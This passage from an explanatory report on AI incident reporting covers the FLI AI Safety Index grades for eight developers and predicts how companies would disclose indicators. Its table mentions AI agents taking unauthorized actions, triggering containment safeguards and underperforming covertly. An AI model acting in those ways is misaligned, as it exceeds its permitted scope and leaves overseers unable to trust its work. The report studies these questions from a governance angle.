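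Peer pressure can also be effective. The nuclear institute presents its grades to the heads of the utilities at a closed meeting, where a poor result embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they value. But utilities mostly serve separate regions and rarely compete for customers. AI companies do compete, and the head of one who learned that a rival had a bad year might use the information or leak it.

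Rival developers share one strong reason to cooperate, because a disaster at any of them could bring public anger and strict laws for all of them. This is probably the best reason to expect them to report anything.

#### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders can rank companies without their permission. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers from A to F. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, grouped under headings such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

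| Company | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

A company can't avoid the index by declining to join, which is a large advantage over a voluntary programme. xAI and three Chinese developers received grades even though none of them belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The index also rewards openness, because a developer that publishes an account of its failures can earn credit for information sharing. The same account would make the developer look worse in a ranking by number of events.

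But the index mostly measures what companies publish, promise and tell the institute in a survey. Its experts can check whether a developer has a policy on reporting incidents, but not how many incidents it failed to report. A company could improve its grade by writing better documents without improving how its models behave. The nearest equivalent in refining is API's Tier 4, which refiners don't use to compare companies.

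The index and a count of events would work better together. The institute could give companies credit for filing a complete return and allowing an outside audit, and ignore the number of events until several years of audited data existed. A developer with good monitors would then benefit from reporting everything the monitors found, and a developer that stayed outside the programme would lose points. The institute could do this without a new law, but a company that now ignores its D grade might also ignore the new scoring.

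### What developers would probably report

No developer has yet faced this choice, so the predictions in the table below are inferred from these incentives and from the record of other industries. They assume a voluntary programme with no outside audit.

| Indicator | Likely reporting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events that outsiders already know about | Full | Hiding them would be pointless and could mislead investors |
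| Share of planned safety tests completed | Full, but with easier plans | Each company writes its own plan |
| Serious events that only the developer knows about | Narrow | A strict reading of the definition avoids lawsuits |
| Lesser unauthorized actions | Narrow | Many borderline cases, and a ranking punishes good monitoring |
| Activations of containment safeguards | Narrow or none | A high count looks bad even when the safeguards work |
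| Agent hours for each company | None in public | Rivals could infer output and plans |
| Gaps in monitoring | None in public | Attackers and plaintiffs could both use them |
| Covert underperformance | None | Companies can rarely identify individual cases |

The prediction about how companies report lesser unauthorized actions matters most for comparing them, and this reporting is also the easiest to change. A developer reports narrowly when it can choose the definition, keep the logs to itself and expect its rivals to do the same. Written rulings on borderline cases would leave developers much less room to choose the definition, and an auditor who picked the logs would prevent developers from keeping them to themselves.

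The prediction about serious private events is less certain. A company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to disclose them, as Anthropic did, and lawyers who worry about investors may overrule those who worry about a negligence suit. That pressure applies only to events that matter to the company's value. A false murder tip that ended up in a spam folder would rarely qualify, even though it might be a useful precursor.
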